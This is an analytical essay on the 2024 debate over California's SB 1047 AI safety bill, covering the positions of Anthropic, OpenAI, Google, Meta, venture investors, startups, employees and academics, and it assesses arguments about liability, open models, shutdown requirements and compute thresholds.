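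The first benefit Amodei listed was that SB 1047 would make companies more honest about safety. He said that some developers had no safety plan, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. The bill would change that with "very little downside". He also expected it to push companies to spend money on AI safety research, because courts would look at the quality of their plans after a disaster.

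Amodei still worried about the powers the state would keep. The Attorney General could ask a court to intervene before any harm had occurred. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, a standard open to interpretation. He thought these powers were probably manageable if officials used them with restraint. He was more critical of the bill's supporters, who he thought had given too little weight to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process" and had created some of the opposition themselves.

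Many people have counted this letter as support. Axios called it "cautious support", and Chun and colleagues listed Anthropic as "pro" in a table of supporters and opponents. But Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and Newsom could have quoted the letter to defend either a signature or a veto. The July letter was headed "Support if amended", while the August letter's heading gave only the bill's number. Lawmakers had made some of the requested changes, so Anthropic's July terms left it free to support the bill or not, and it stopped short of doing so. Anthropic was more explicit about SB 53 in 2025, when it announced that it "is endorsing" the bill.

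Self-interest probably made the bill easier for Anthropic to accept. Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required, so compliance would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one. The bill would also have held competitors to their promises. But self-interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position, since the company asked for more liability after a disaster, which it would have faced along with everyone else.

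### OpenAI's case for leaving it to Washington

OpenAI declared its opposition on the same day, 21 August, in a letter to Wiener copied to Newsom and the whole Assembly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company was joining others in "respectfully opposing SB 1047" (OpenAI, 2024).

The table by Chun and colleagues nevertheless wrongly lists OpenAI as a supporter. It also gives Scott Wiener's first name as Anthony and calls Nancy Pelosi a senator, and the paper's main text wrongly includes the customer checks among the provisions that lawmakers removed. The OpenAI error matters because Chun and colleagues use the table, which shows two frontier companies on each side, to argue that the split over SB 1047 ignored traditional dividing lines. In fact, three of the four companies opposed the bill and the fourth, Anthropic, was favorable without endorsing it, so the industry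 was less evenly divided than the table suggests.

Kwon argued mainly that the federal government should regulate AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because these are matters of national security and federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. If states built their own teams, he wrote, they would compete with Washington for a small number of specialists and leave every agency weaker. He also argued that a single federal policy would spare companies "a patchwork of state laws" and help the United States stay ahead of China. He saw a role for states in subjects such as deepfakes, biased hiring software and the construction of data centers.

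In his letter to Newsom, Amodei agreed that risks to national security "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but he did not believe that Congress would act in time. Much of the disagreement between the two companies was therefore about whether Congress would do so. Wiener shared Amodei's doubts. He told Bloomberg TV that regulation should come from Washington but that Congress had a very poor record on technology, and he said he would support a strong federal law even if it overrode his own.

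The federal measures Kwon named had different purposes from SB 1047. One bill would have given congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to computing resources for research, and a third would have funded AI education. He also cited President Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House. In legislative hearings, Wiener objected to relying on voluntary promises, saying that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

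OpenAI also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon cited Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, who had written that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Moving would not have helped a company much, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. A company could have avoided the bill by not selling there, but it would have lost access to one of the largest economies in the world.

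Wiener complained that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, he objected to state officials enforcing such rules and did not say the rules themselves were wrong. Anthropic had given lawmakers a list of amendments to negotiate over, but OpenAI proposed none, and none could have satisfied its objection to the state's involvement. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had all registered lobbyists working on the bill.

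OpenAI had earlier sounded much more supportive of regulation. Altman had testified to Congress in favor of government intervention and signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important "to get independent review before starting to train future systems". In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, written two days after Kwon's letter, former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) reminded Newsom and legislative leaders of Altman's record. "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it," they wrote. They added that OpenAI had also threatened to leave over the European Union's AI Act but had not done so.

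The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. Altman made his best-known appeal to Congress, and a person can consistently want federal rules and oppose state ones. But Kwon offered no federal bill that would have made developers test their models or be held accountable for a disaster, so in practice OpenAI was asking California to wait for a law that Congress was not about to pass. Saunders and Kokotajlo made the stronger point that most of the bill's requirements matched voluntary commitments AI developers, including OpenAI, had already made. If OpenAI was keeping those commitments, SB 1047 should have added only modest costs.

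### Google, Meta and Microsoft

The three older technology companies wrote to lawmakers before the August amendments, so they objected to a stricter bill than the one that reached Newsom. According to The Markup, Google warned that the bill would turn California into "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener in June that the bill would deter innovation when the state should be promoting it.

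Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times. It argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they might be held responsible for everything that strangers did with them. This objection mattered less to Google and OpenAI, which mostly offered their best models only through their own services.

Microsoft's reasons are less clear. The Markup lists it among the opponents and mentions a lengthy letter from the company but doesn't quote it. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and sold the kind of cloud computing that the bill's customer checks and pricing rules would have affected, and either could have been a reason to object.

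Business groups made some of the most specific criticisms. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the early version made developers judge a model's hazards before training it, when there was no model to test. A favorable judgment exempted them from most of the bill's duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption in June. The Chamber probably did not want that change, since every developer of a covered model would then have had to assess its risks.

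Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill after the August amendments, the San Francisco Standard reported in September. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, explaining the opposition, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that companies were terrified of being held to the standards that apply to other American products. That may well describe some of them, but Anthropic had asked lawmakers to center the bill on liability after a disaster. It mainly objected to letting officials act before one occurred.

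### The employees who disagreed

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta published a statement supporting it. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help attackers damage critical infrastructure. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" to test for such dangers and to put reasonable safeguards in place. As people who did the work, they were contradicting the companies' claims about how burdensome the bill would be.

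Axios reported around 120 signatures, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. Citing the San Francisco Standard, Tech.co added that 37 of the signers, about a third, then worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Some others had already left one of these companies, and a few people signed anonymously.

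The well-known signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google, and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI systems smarter than people. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed, giving SB 1047 the plain support that the company's chief executive had withheld in August.

The statement doesn't show what most employees thought, because the 37 people who signed it were a tiny share of the staff at three large companies and chose to come forward. It is better evidence that some of the people whose work the bill would have regulated didn't accept the companies' argument to lawmakers that it would hold back innovation. They had little to gain from saying so, and those who signed under their own names took a risk with their careers.

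William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the two former OpenAI employees who had written to Newsom in August, were among the signers. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. Hetzner reported that Kokotajlo had also given up his equity to avoid signing an agreement barring him from speaking about OpenAI. Their letter accused the company of threatening to take away equity worth millions of dollars from departing employees who refused to give up the right to criticize it. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Markup that the company had since removed those terms and that its policy protected employees' right to raise concerns.

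Kokotajlo thought an incident in India showed why the bill was necessary. In 2022, Microsoft gave a few thousand users there early access to an OpenAI model, GPT-4, without the approval that OpenAI's internal safety rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. But the bill as written would probably not have applied to GPT-4, since even the leading models in mid-2024 used only about a tenth of the computing power needed to be covered. His example better supports protecting whistleblowers in general than the particular protections in SB 1047.

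The bill's whistleblower protections caused more disagreement among its supporters than among its opponents. Lawmakers strengthened them in June, after current and former AI employees published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their letters. Anthropic objected that vague wording could encourage spurious complaints that leaked its intellectual property. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of Anthropic's amendments but still cited the company as an example for OpenAI, because it had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then acknowledged that the bill had improved.

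Employees at these companies have since had more support from their bosses, though for a different request. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the federal government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

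## Venture capitalists, startups and open-model developers against SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and expected to have to obey it. Most of the startups that opposed the bill would have had no duties under it, but they and their investors argued that it would still hurt them because large companies would stop giving away the models that startups build on. That argument was serious, but the campaign also relied on simpler claims, such as that founders could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, and several were wrong.

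### Trade associations first, investors later

Trade associations were the first to organize against SB 1047. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, nine had registered their opposition by April 2024, including the California Chamber of Commerce and three groups that represent technology companies: TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the Chamber of Progress. A coalition of associations wrote that federal agencies were already drafting safety guidelines for large models and that a California law would leave developers unsure which standards to follow.

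Large companies could oppose the bill through these groups without signing a letter themselves. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta all belonged to TechNet. But an association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member thought. TechNet opposed the bill while Anthropic was negotiating over it, and Microsoft told KQED in August that it had taken no position, although The Markup had grouped it with the opponents.

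The Chamber of Progress wanted as many rival models as possible, and it argued that special rules for the largest ones would entrench the companies that already had them. That helps explain why, in its letter opposing the bill, it praised CalCompute, which would have given newcomers cheaper computing power. Pluribus News reported that the group also derided the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies". The Senate committee's staff replied that the industry's own leaders had publicly warned of such dangers.

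Investors and founders joined the opposition later. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described AI entrepreneurs stepping up their efforts in early June, more than two weeks after the Senate had passed the bill. Wiener was an unlikely target for them because his work on housing had made him "one of the tech industry's favorite legislators", the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) wrote.

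The most prominent opponent was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose funds held stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, predicted in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, an interview a16z published in June, that most startups would have to leave the state and that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed". Y Combinator circulated a letter to lawmakers. The Markup counted more than 130 founders among the signers, and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies, some of them in health care and finance. The AI Alliance, a group IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, also opposed the bill.

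Opponents of the bill reused one another's wording. In August, the National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) included a passage on federal rules that closely tracked the trade associations' letter from the spring. In September, an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto gathered 228 signers, including academics, founders, an a16z partner and a director of the Chamber of Progress. It warned of "a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion" but on small businesses, in a sentence taken almost word for word from an a16z letter that Goldman had quoted in July. The bill's sponsors were also giving supporters sample messages at the time, so neither side's letters were entirely spontaneous.

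Wiener complained that the investors attacked the bill without trying to improve it. In an open letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that Y Combinator had been among the first groups he consulted in 2023 and that he was still waiting for detailed proposals from either firm. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, answered on 2 August with 14 pages of objections (a16z, 2024). He urged Wiener to reconsider the perjury clause but offered no alternative wording for the bill.

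In December 2024, after the veto, a16z partner Martin Casado said he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). His firm still went on to fund political committees that campaign on AI.

### What the lobbying filings show

California's lobbying disclosures don't show how much anyone spent on SB 1047. Companies and associations report their total lobbying costs each quarter and list the bills they worked on, but they don't break those costs down by bill.

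CalMatters found that lobbying of state policymakers cost nearly $168 million from July to September 2024, up from $131 million in the spring and a record for a single quarter. Google spent the most, $10.7 million, which was also its own quarterly record for lobbying the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024).

SB 1047 was one of Google's priorities that summer, but Google's filing covered more than 30 bills, LAist reported. Google was also fighting AB 886, which would have forced technology platforms to pay news outlets. That bill threatened Google's existing business more directly and may account for more of the increase. Google gave another $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, when the legislature had already passed SB 1047.

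The associations' filings also don't show how much they spent on SB 1047 alone. The Chamber of Progress listed it among 30 bills in the same quarter, according to records reproduced by California Target Book. The California Chamber of Commerce spent just under $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2024, when trade groups were SB 1047's main opponents, but that covered more than 100 pieces of legislation (KQED).

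Advertising is just as hard to assign. In July, the journalist Shakeel Hashim reported that the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, had spent more than $150,000 on Facebook ads against AI regulation (Hashim). The ads urged people to oppose "anti-innovation" laws.

### Why startups expected to lose their models

The opponents' main argument had four steps:

1. A large developer publishes the weights of a powerful model, and anyone can download them.
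2. A stranger modifies the model, perhaps by training away its refusals, and uses it to cause a disaster.
3. The state sues the original developer for not having taken enough care to prevent this.
4. Developers see the danger and keep their next models private, so startups have to pay for access or make do with something worse.

Startups had reason to care whether large companies kept releasing AI models and tools for free. Google had released BERT, an early language model that others built on, and two of the most widely used tools for training AI, Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch, were also free. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese developers still took the lead in open models.

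Nobody seriously disputed the first two steps. The third was possible because the duty of reasonable care covered modified copies, but the state would have had to show that the developer had been careless, not just that a criminal had misused the model.

The fourth step was a prediction about how companies would behave. Meta's prediction about its own behavior is relevant evidence, although Meta had an interest in sounding ready to withdraw. As a precedent, a16z noted that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This precedent is only partly useful, since Apple's concern was a competition law for large platforms, not liability for disasters.

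Some people outside the investors' campaign partly shared the worry. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Goldman that he agreed with making developers more accountable. But he thought the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers, which help scientists and regulators understand the technology.

### One model and four companies

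Suppose a company like Meta trained an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million. It would have been a covered model under the final version of SB 1047, because it exceeds both the computing and the $100 million cost thresholds. The table shows how the bill would have affected that developer and three smaller companies.

| Company | What it does | Its own duties | Indirect exposure |
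|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Trains and publishes the model | All of them, including reasonable care over modified copies | Not applicable |
| Medical startup | Fine-tunes the model for $50,000 | None | Has to find another model if the developer stops publishing |
| Richly funded startup | Fine-tunes the model with 4 × 10^25 operations for $40 million | All of them, for its new version | The same |
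| Small AI lab | Trains its own model from scratch for $20 million | None | Little, unless it relies on others' open models |

Encode Justice estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. At that rate, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations, the scale the bill covered, would cost at least $30 million. Very few startups spend that much modifying someone else's model.

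Ramaswamy nevertheless wrote that the bill would apply to startups, on the grounds that many, including several funded by a16z, had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold referred to the cost of the computing power used to train one model, and a startup also has to pay for staff, offices and failed experiments with the money it raises. To show that even well-funded startups had little left over for lawyers, he cited an article about OpenAI, which was expecting to lose as much as $5 billion that year.

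His count of existing models was also misleading. He wrote that at least three already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. The threshold for models trained from scratch, as these were, was 10^26 operations, and none of the three reached it.

Ramaswamy was right that the July text had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. Lawmakers added the $10 million floor in August. He also warned that the computing thresholds would soon cover ordinary companies, just as 1990s export controls on supercomputers would now cover an iPhone. The dollar thresholds addressed this concern well, because as computing power gets cheaper, a model of any given size will eventually cost too little to be covered.

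Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, had a related fear, that officials "could move the threshold up or down". The July text did let the proposed Frontier Model Division change the computing threshold starting in 2027, so a startup planning several years ahead could not be sure it would stay exempt.

The broadest claim was that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill did cover modified copies, with no minimum size, but it extended the original developer's responsibilities to them and gave the medical startup none. Scott Alexander made the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, writing that once a large company had tested its model, others could retrain or fine-tune it without further tests. He should have made an exception for fine-tuning on the scale of the richly funded startup in the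 table.

Midha's charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out small ones, therefore has a problem, because small companies had no rules to follow. Alexander added in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* that OpenAI, Meta and Google, the supposed beneficiaries, had all opposed the bill. The charge made more sense for a new company just above the $100 million threshold, which would have had the same audits and paperwork as Google but far fewer lawyers. Because a16z described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers, it may have expected to own part of such a company.

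### Prison, proof and lawsuits

According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The warning was based on the bill's perjury clause, which lawmakers removed in August. Wiener called the warning "categorically false" because perjury requires knowingly lying under oath, not just making an incorrect prediction.

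Wiener was right that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, as Ramaswamy conceded, but Ramaswamy had a more reasonable complaint about the clause. Executives would have had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that a model might cause, which nobody knows precisely. He expected their lawyers to protect them by listing every imaginable danger, so the state would receive long documents with little useful information.

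Opponents also claimed that developers would have to prove their models harmless. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, and a16z made a similar claim. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, replied that the bill had only ever asked for "reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from certainty. That was true of the version a16z was attacking, but not of the April version, which let developers escape most duties only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, a much more demanding test. A developer that could not pass this test could still train the model with safeguards.

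Wiener himself inaccurately told the investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. The July text allowed penalties before any harm, and Anthropic complained about this later that month.

He argued more persuasively that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whatever the model had cost. Ramaswamy answered that software companies usually limit this risk through contracts with their users, and that California courts respect such contracts when the loss is purely financial. Those contracts would give developers little protection in the disasters SB 1047 addressed, because the victims of a biological weapon would not have signed a contract with the company whose model helped make it.

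The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener said it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy replied that the text did not say so, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. He also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had no effect outside California. Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these, but a startup could not have relied on both. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicized a forecast by Encina Advisors, a consulting firm, that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave.

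### Lessig's circuit breaker

Opponents said the shutdown requirement would kill open models, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. Ramaswamy pointed out that the July text exempted modified versions and other "derivatives" outside the developer's control, but still covered every copy of the original model. Wiener said he had never intended the requirement to cover models outside the developer's control, and the final text exempted such copies of both originals and derivatives.

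Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supported the bill, argued in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024) that its shutdown requirement would make open models more attractive to build on. The bill required only the ability to shut a model down and a plan for when to do it. Lessig compared this to requiring circuit breakers in electrical grids, which nobody thinks has ruined the market for electrical products. He reasoned that a startup building on an unreasonably dangerous model could itself be sued, so it should prefer a model that someone can stop in an emergency.

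a16z had already raised two objections that apply to this argument. A shutdown mechanism might give hackers a way in, like a backdoor in encrypted software. And if a court ordered a shutdown at the Attorney General's request, every startup relying on that model could lose its service overnight.

Lessig's comparison also works better for closed models than for open ones. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it usually cannot stop copies that others have downloaded. Lessig acknowledged that the duty did not cover such copies. The bill would have made open models safer mainly by requiring developers to test them before release, and startups might well have valued that.

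He also rejected the claim that developers would be liable whenever someone misused their models, and asked which other American industry was free to ignore unreasonable risks of mass casualties. He accepted that it was sensible for open-source licenses to protect programmers from claims over ordinary financial losses, but saw no reason to extend that protection to catastrophes.

The opponents' best answer to Lessig was that he had explained why startups would want open models, while they feared that Meta would stop supplying them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot watch for misuse, block a user or fix a fault in downloaded copies, as it could with a closed model, and other people can train away the safeguards. If a future model were dangerous enough, a court might decide that the only reasonable precaution was not to publish its weights. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor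 and investor, told KQED that the mere threat of a suit would discourage large companies from sharing models with small ones.

The policy writer Dean Ball narrowed his version of this argument as the bill changed. In February, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". After amendments, he wrote in *SB 1047 is amended*, also in Hyperdimensional, that it would make open models "challenging, if not impossible" at the frontier, and specified that he meant the future frontier. Supporters could accept some of that restriction, since preventing the open release of a model that could help kill thousands of people was close to the bill's purpose. Ball and the investors thought California was giving up useful models to prevent a danger that nobody had yet shown to exist.

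## Prominent academics on both sides of SB 1047

AI's best-known scientists disagreed about how dangerous future models might become. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, and Yann LeCun opposed it. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

Colleagues at UC Berkeley also disagreed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, supported the bill, while Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez, Matei Zaharia and Ben Recht opposed it. The bill's sponsors claimed more than 70 academic researchers as supporters, and 64 academics signed one of the letters against it. These counts are weak evidence of what academics thought overall, because both groups were self-selected and made up a tiny share of the people working on AI in universities.

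### Four professors write to Newsom

Hinton and Bengio had praised the bill since February 2024. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted them in response to the Chamber of Progress, which had dismissed the dangers as imaginary. Hinton recalled that when he trained an early version of the algorithms behind ChatGPT forty years before, nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He wanted legislation "with real teeth". Bengio said AI systems above a certain level of capability could threaten democracies and public safety, so developers should test them properly.

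On 7 August they, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stressed how little the bill required. The bill set up no licensing system, did not make companies get permission before training or releasing a model, and did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for a disaster however careful it has been. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and thought it less restrictive than the rules in Europe and China.

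The four professors did not trust companies to keep voluntary promises that they had strong incentives to break. They cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let an industry police itself. But they also praised SB 1047 for relying on companies' own risk assessments, which is a form of self-policing. Bengio's argument had the same problem a week later, when he wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework". The bill's third-party audits partly addressed this problem.

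In early September, Lessig and other academics published a second statement of support. They admitted that the bill did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward", Axios reported.

### Fei-Fei Li's article and the replies

Fei-Fei Li made the best-known academic case against SB 1047. She is a Stanford professor who created ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that helped start the deep-learning boom. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with her.

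In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, published in Fortune on 6 August, Li (2024) made four main objections:

- The bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use.
- Its "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on open models, because someone might later delete them.
- Universities, which depend on open models, would suffer badly.
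- The bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (NYU), answered Li point by point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He wrote that developers would not have to predict every use, because the bill concerned only critical harms such as mass casualties, and that even for those it required only reasonable safeguards. Li had mentioned neither limit, so a reader who knew only her article could have concluded that a developer would be held responsible for any crime committed with its model.

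Li's objection to the shutdown requirement was stronger than her critics acknowledged. Marcus thought the latest version exempted open models once they left the developer's control, and Bengio made the same point in Fortune on 15 August. But when Li wrote, the exemption did not yet cover unmodified copies. Her fear of deletion also had some basis, because the April version let the Attorney General ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, though only after harm or when a threat was imminent.

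Marcus also complained that Li proposed no other way to prevent mass casualties or large cyberattacks. She offered to help Wiener write a better bill, but her article never mentioned weapons or cyberattacks. She wrote that SB 1047 failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve" and named bias and deepfakes, which the bill was not meant to address.

### How likely a catastrophe was

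The four professors acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. They still considered the risks probable enough to justify safety testing, and thought some could emerge within years rather than decades.

LeCun thought policymakers should ignore "fringe AI doomers", according to Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection of arguments and quotations compiled by opponents of the bill. The word "fringe" was an odd fit because the group included the two people with whom he had shared the Turing Award, although their prestige did not mean they were right about the future. Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor and investor, said that the 2023 statement on extinction had alarmed leaders in Washington with a science-fiction scenario that had "little basis in reality".

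The professors replied that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is a good answer to companies that feared paying for a disaster, since they would have to pay only if they caused one. But even companies that never caused a disaster would have had to pay for audits, tests and lawyers every year.

The University of California researchers had a more technical objection. Their letter was signed by 43 academics in California, 21 elsewhere and six people from industry, by Context Fund's count. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that they criticized the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". If researchers cannot reliably measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a law that depends on such measurements may restrict harmless models and miss dangerous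 ones.

Wiener accepted part of this. He told the Senate committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, but that its performance on any one task is harder to predict. He concluded that developers had to test each larger model, because nobody could rule out a dangerous ability without testing. The researchers could take the same uncertainty as a reason to wait for better science.

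Wiener had the better argument about testing. A company spending over $100 million on one model can bear the expense of an unnecessary test and perhaps a delay, whereas a missed danger could kill thousands of people. The researchers' objection is stronger against penalties, because a court would have had to decide whether a company had responded reasonably to test results that experts might interpret differently.

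Some opponents took the dangers of AI seriously. Zachary Kallenborn, an adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, signed the September *Open Letter* asking for a veto. He commented that AI risks were "worth worry" but that researchers needed to describe them better before lawmakers acted.

### Regulating models or their uses

Ng wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, not the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb. He told Goldman in a July interview that he would love to see rules against nonconsensual deepfake pornography.

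Many academics agreed with him. Surya Ganguli, an associate professor at Stanford, wrote "Regulate use cases" when he signed the veto letter. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, suggested rules for specific harms such as deepfake impersonation and self-driving car crashes. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher and former professor, thought people should use a model only for purposes it had been validated for, and he did not want the law to punish the researcher who had created it.

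Rules on how AI is used work well when the user is a hospital, a bank or a carmaker, because regulators can find it and it has a lot to lose. They are much less useful against the disasters covered by SB 1047. Someone making a biological weapon is already committing a serious crime and is unlikely to obey a rule about AI, so the developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the attack. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that his bill encouraged developers to reduce risks before their AI is used.

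Bengio (2024) wrote in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that people were using an open model to generate child pornography on a massive scale. This was illegal and broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could take the model back. The model was too small for SB 1047 to cover, but the example shows why he wanted developers to look for dangers before a release.

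Ng's comparison with motors also has the weakness Anthropic saw in the comparison with laptops, because a company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can remove those refusals from an open model, but a developer can still decide not to publish a very dangerous model.

Wiener told Goldman that other California bills dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination and that "you can't do everything in one bill". That was a fair reply to Li, because her complaint about bias and deepfakes was a reason to pass those bills too.

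Li also called the bill's computing and cost threshold arbitrary. Business groups had told the Senate committee that small models could be riskier than large ones, and they were right that size only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. But the threshold exempted universities and nearly all startups. Without it, lawmakers would have had to regulate many of the people Li wanted to protect, or find another way to exempt them.

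### What universities stood to lose

Li acknowledged that academic models were too small for SB 1047 to cover. She worried that this would change if governments invested much more in public research. But for the bill to cover a university's model, the university would have had to spend over $100 million on computing power for that model alone, and a model of that size could be just as dangerous as a company's.

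The more immediate worry was that companies would stop publishing their models for fear of liability. Li asked how universities could train the next generation of AI researchers if students had no suitable models to study. Gonzalez wrote that open models were essential to AI research, including safety research. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, explained in an 8 August letter that researchers and regulators can more easily test an open model's capabilities and risks. A group of Caltech staff and alumni called the bill "a significant threat to our ability to advance research".

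Marcus mainly answered that most of the bill's requirements applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. This does not address the indirect harm to a laboratory that could never afford to train such a model but might want to study one. If companies had stopped publishing their best models, universities could have kept using those they had already downloaded but would gradually have fallen behind. Safety researchers would have lost the most, since they need to examine the newest and most capable models.

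Bengio accepted that the bill would place some burden on open-source models. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He wrote that complying with the bill would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models far more advanced than those of 2024. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable. The University of California researchers doubted that the bill's exemptions for open-weight models were sufficient.

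William Wang, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, worried instead that the bill would divert resources from the university's core academic programs, but he did not explain how. No university was training a covered model, so none would have had to pay for an audit.

Li also complained that universities had far less data and computing power than large companies, and called for more public investment. Her article did not mention CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the bill, which Mozilla praised two days later. The bill's early versions would also have let cloud companies give universities free or discounted computing despite its rule on uniform prices. Li could reasonably have answered that CalCompute had no guaranteed funding and that a public cluster would not replace a free model that had cost a company $100 million to train.

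### Startups, employers and safety centers

Critics of Li pointed to her business interests. She co-founded World Labs, an AI startup whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned hard against SB 1047 (Pillay and Booth, 2024, in TIME). The company had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The author's note on her Fortune article did not mention World Labs and described her only as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI".

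LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist but signed the veto letter as a professor at NYU. Stoica signed as a Berkeley professor, without mentioning that he had co-founded Databricks. Ng had founded several AI businesses, including the investment firm AI Fund.

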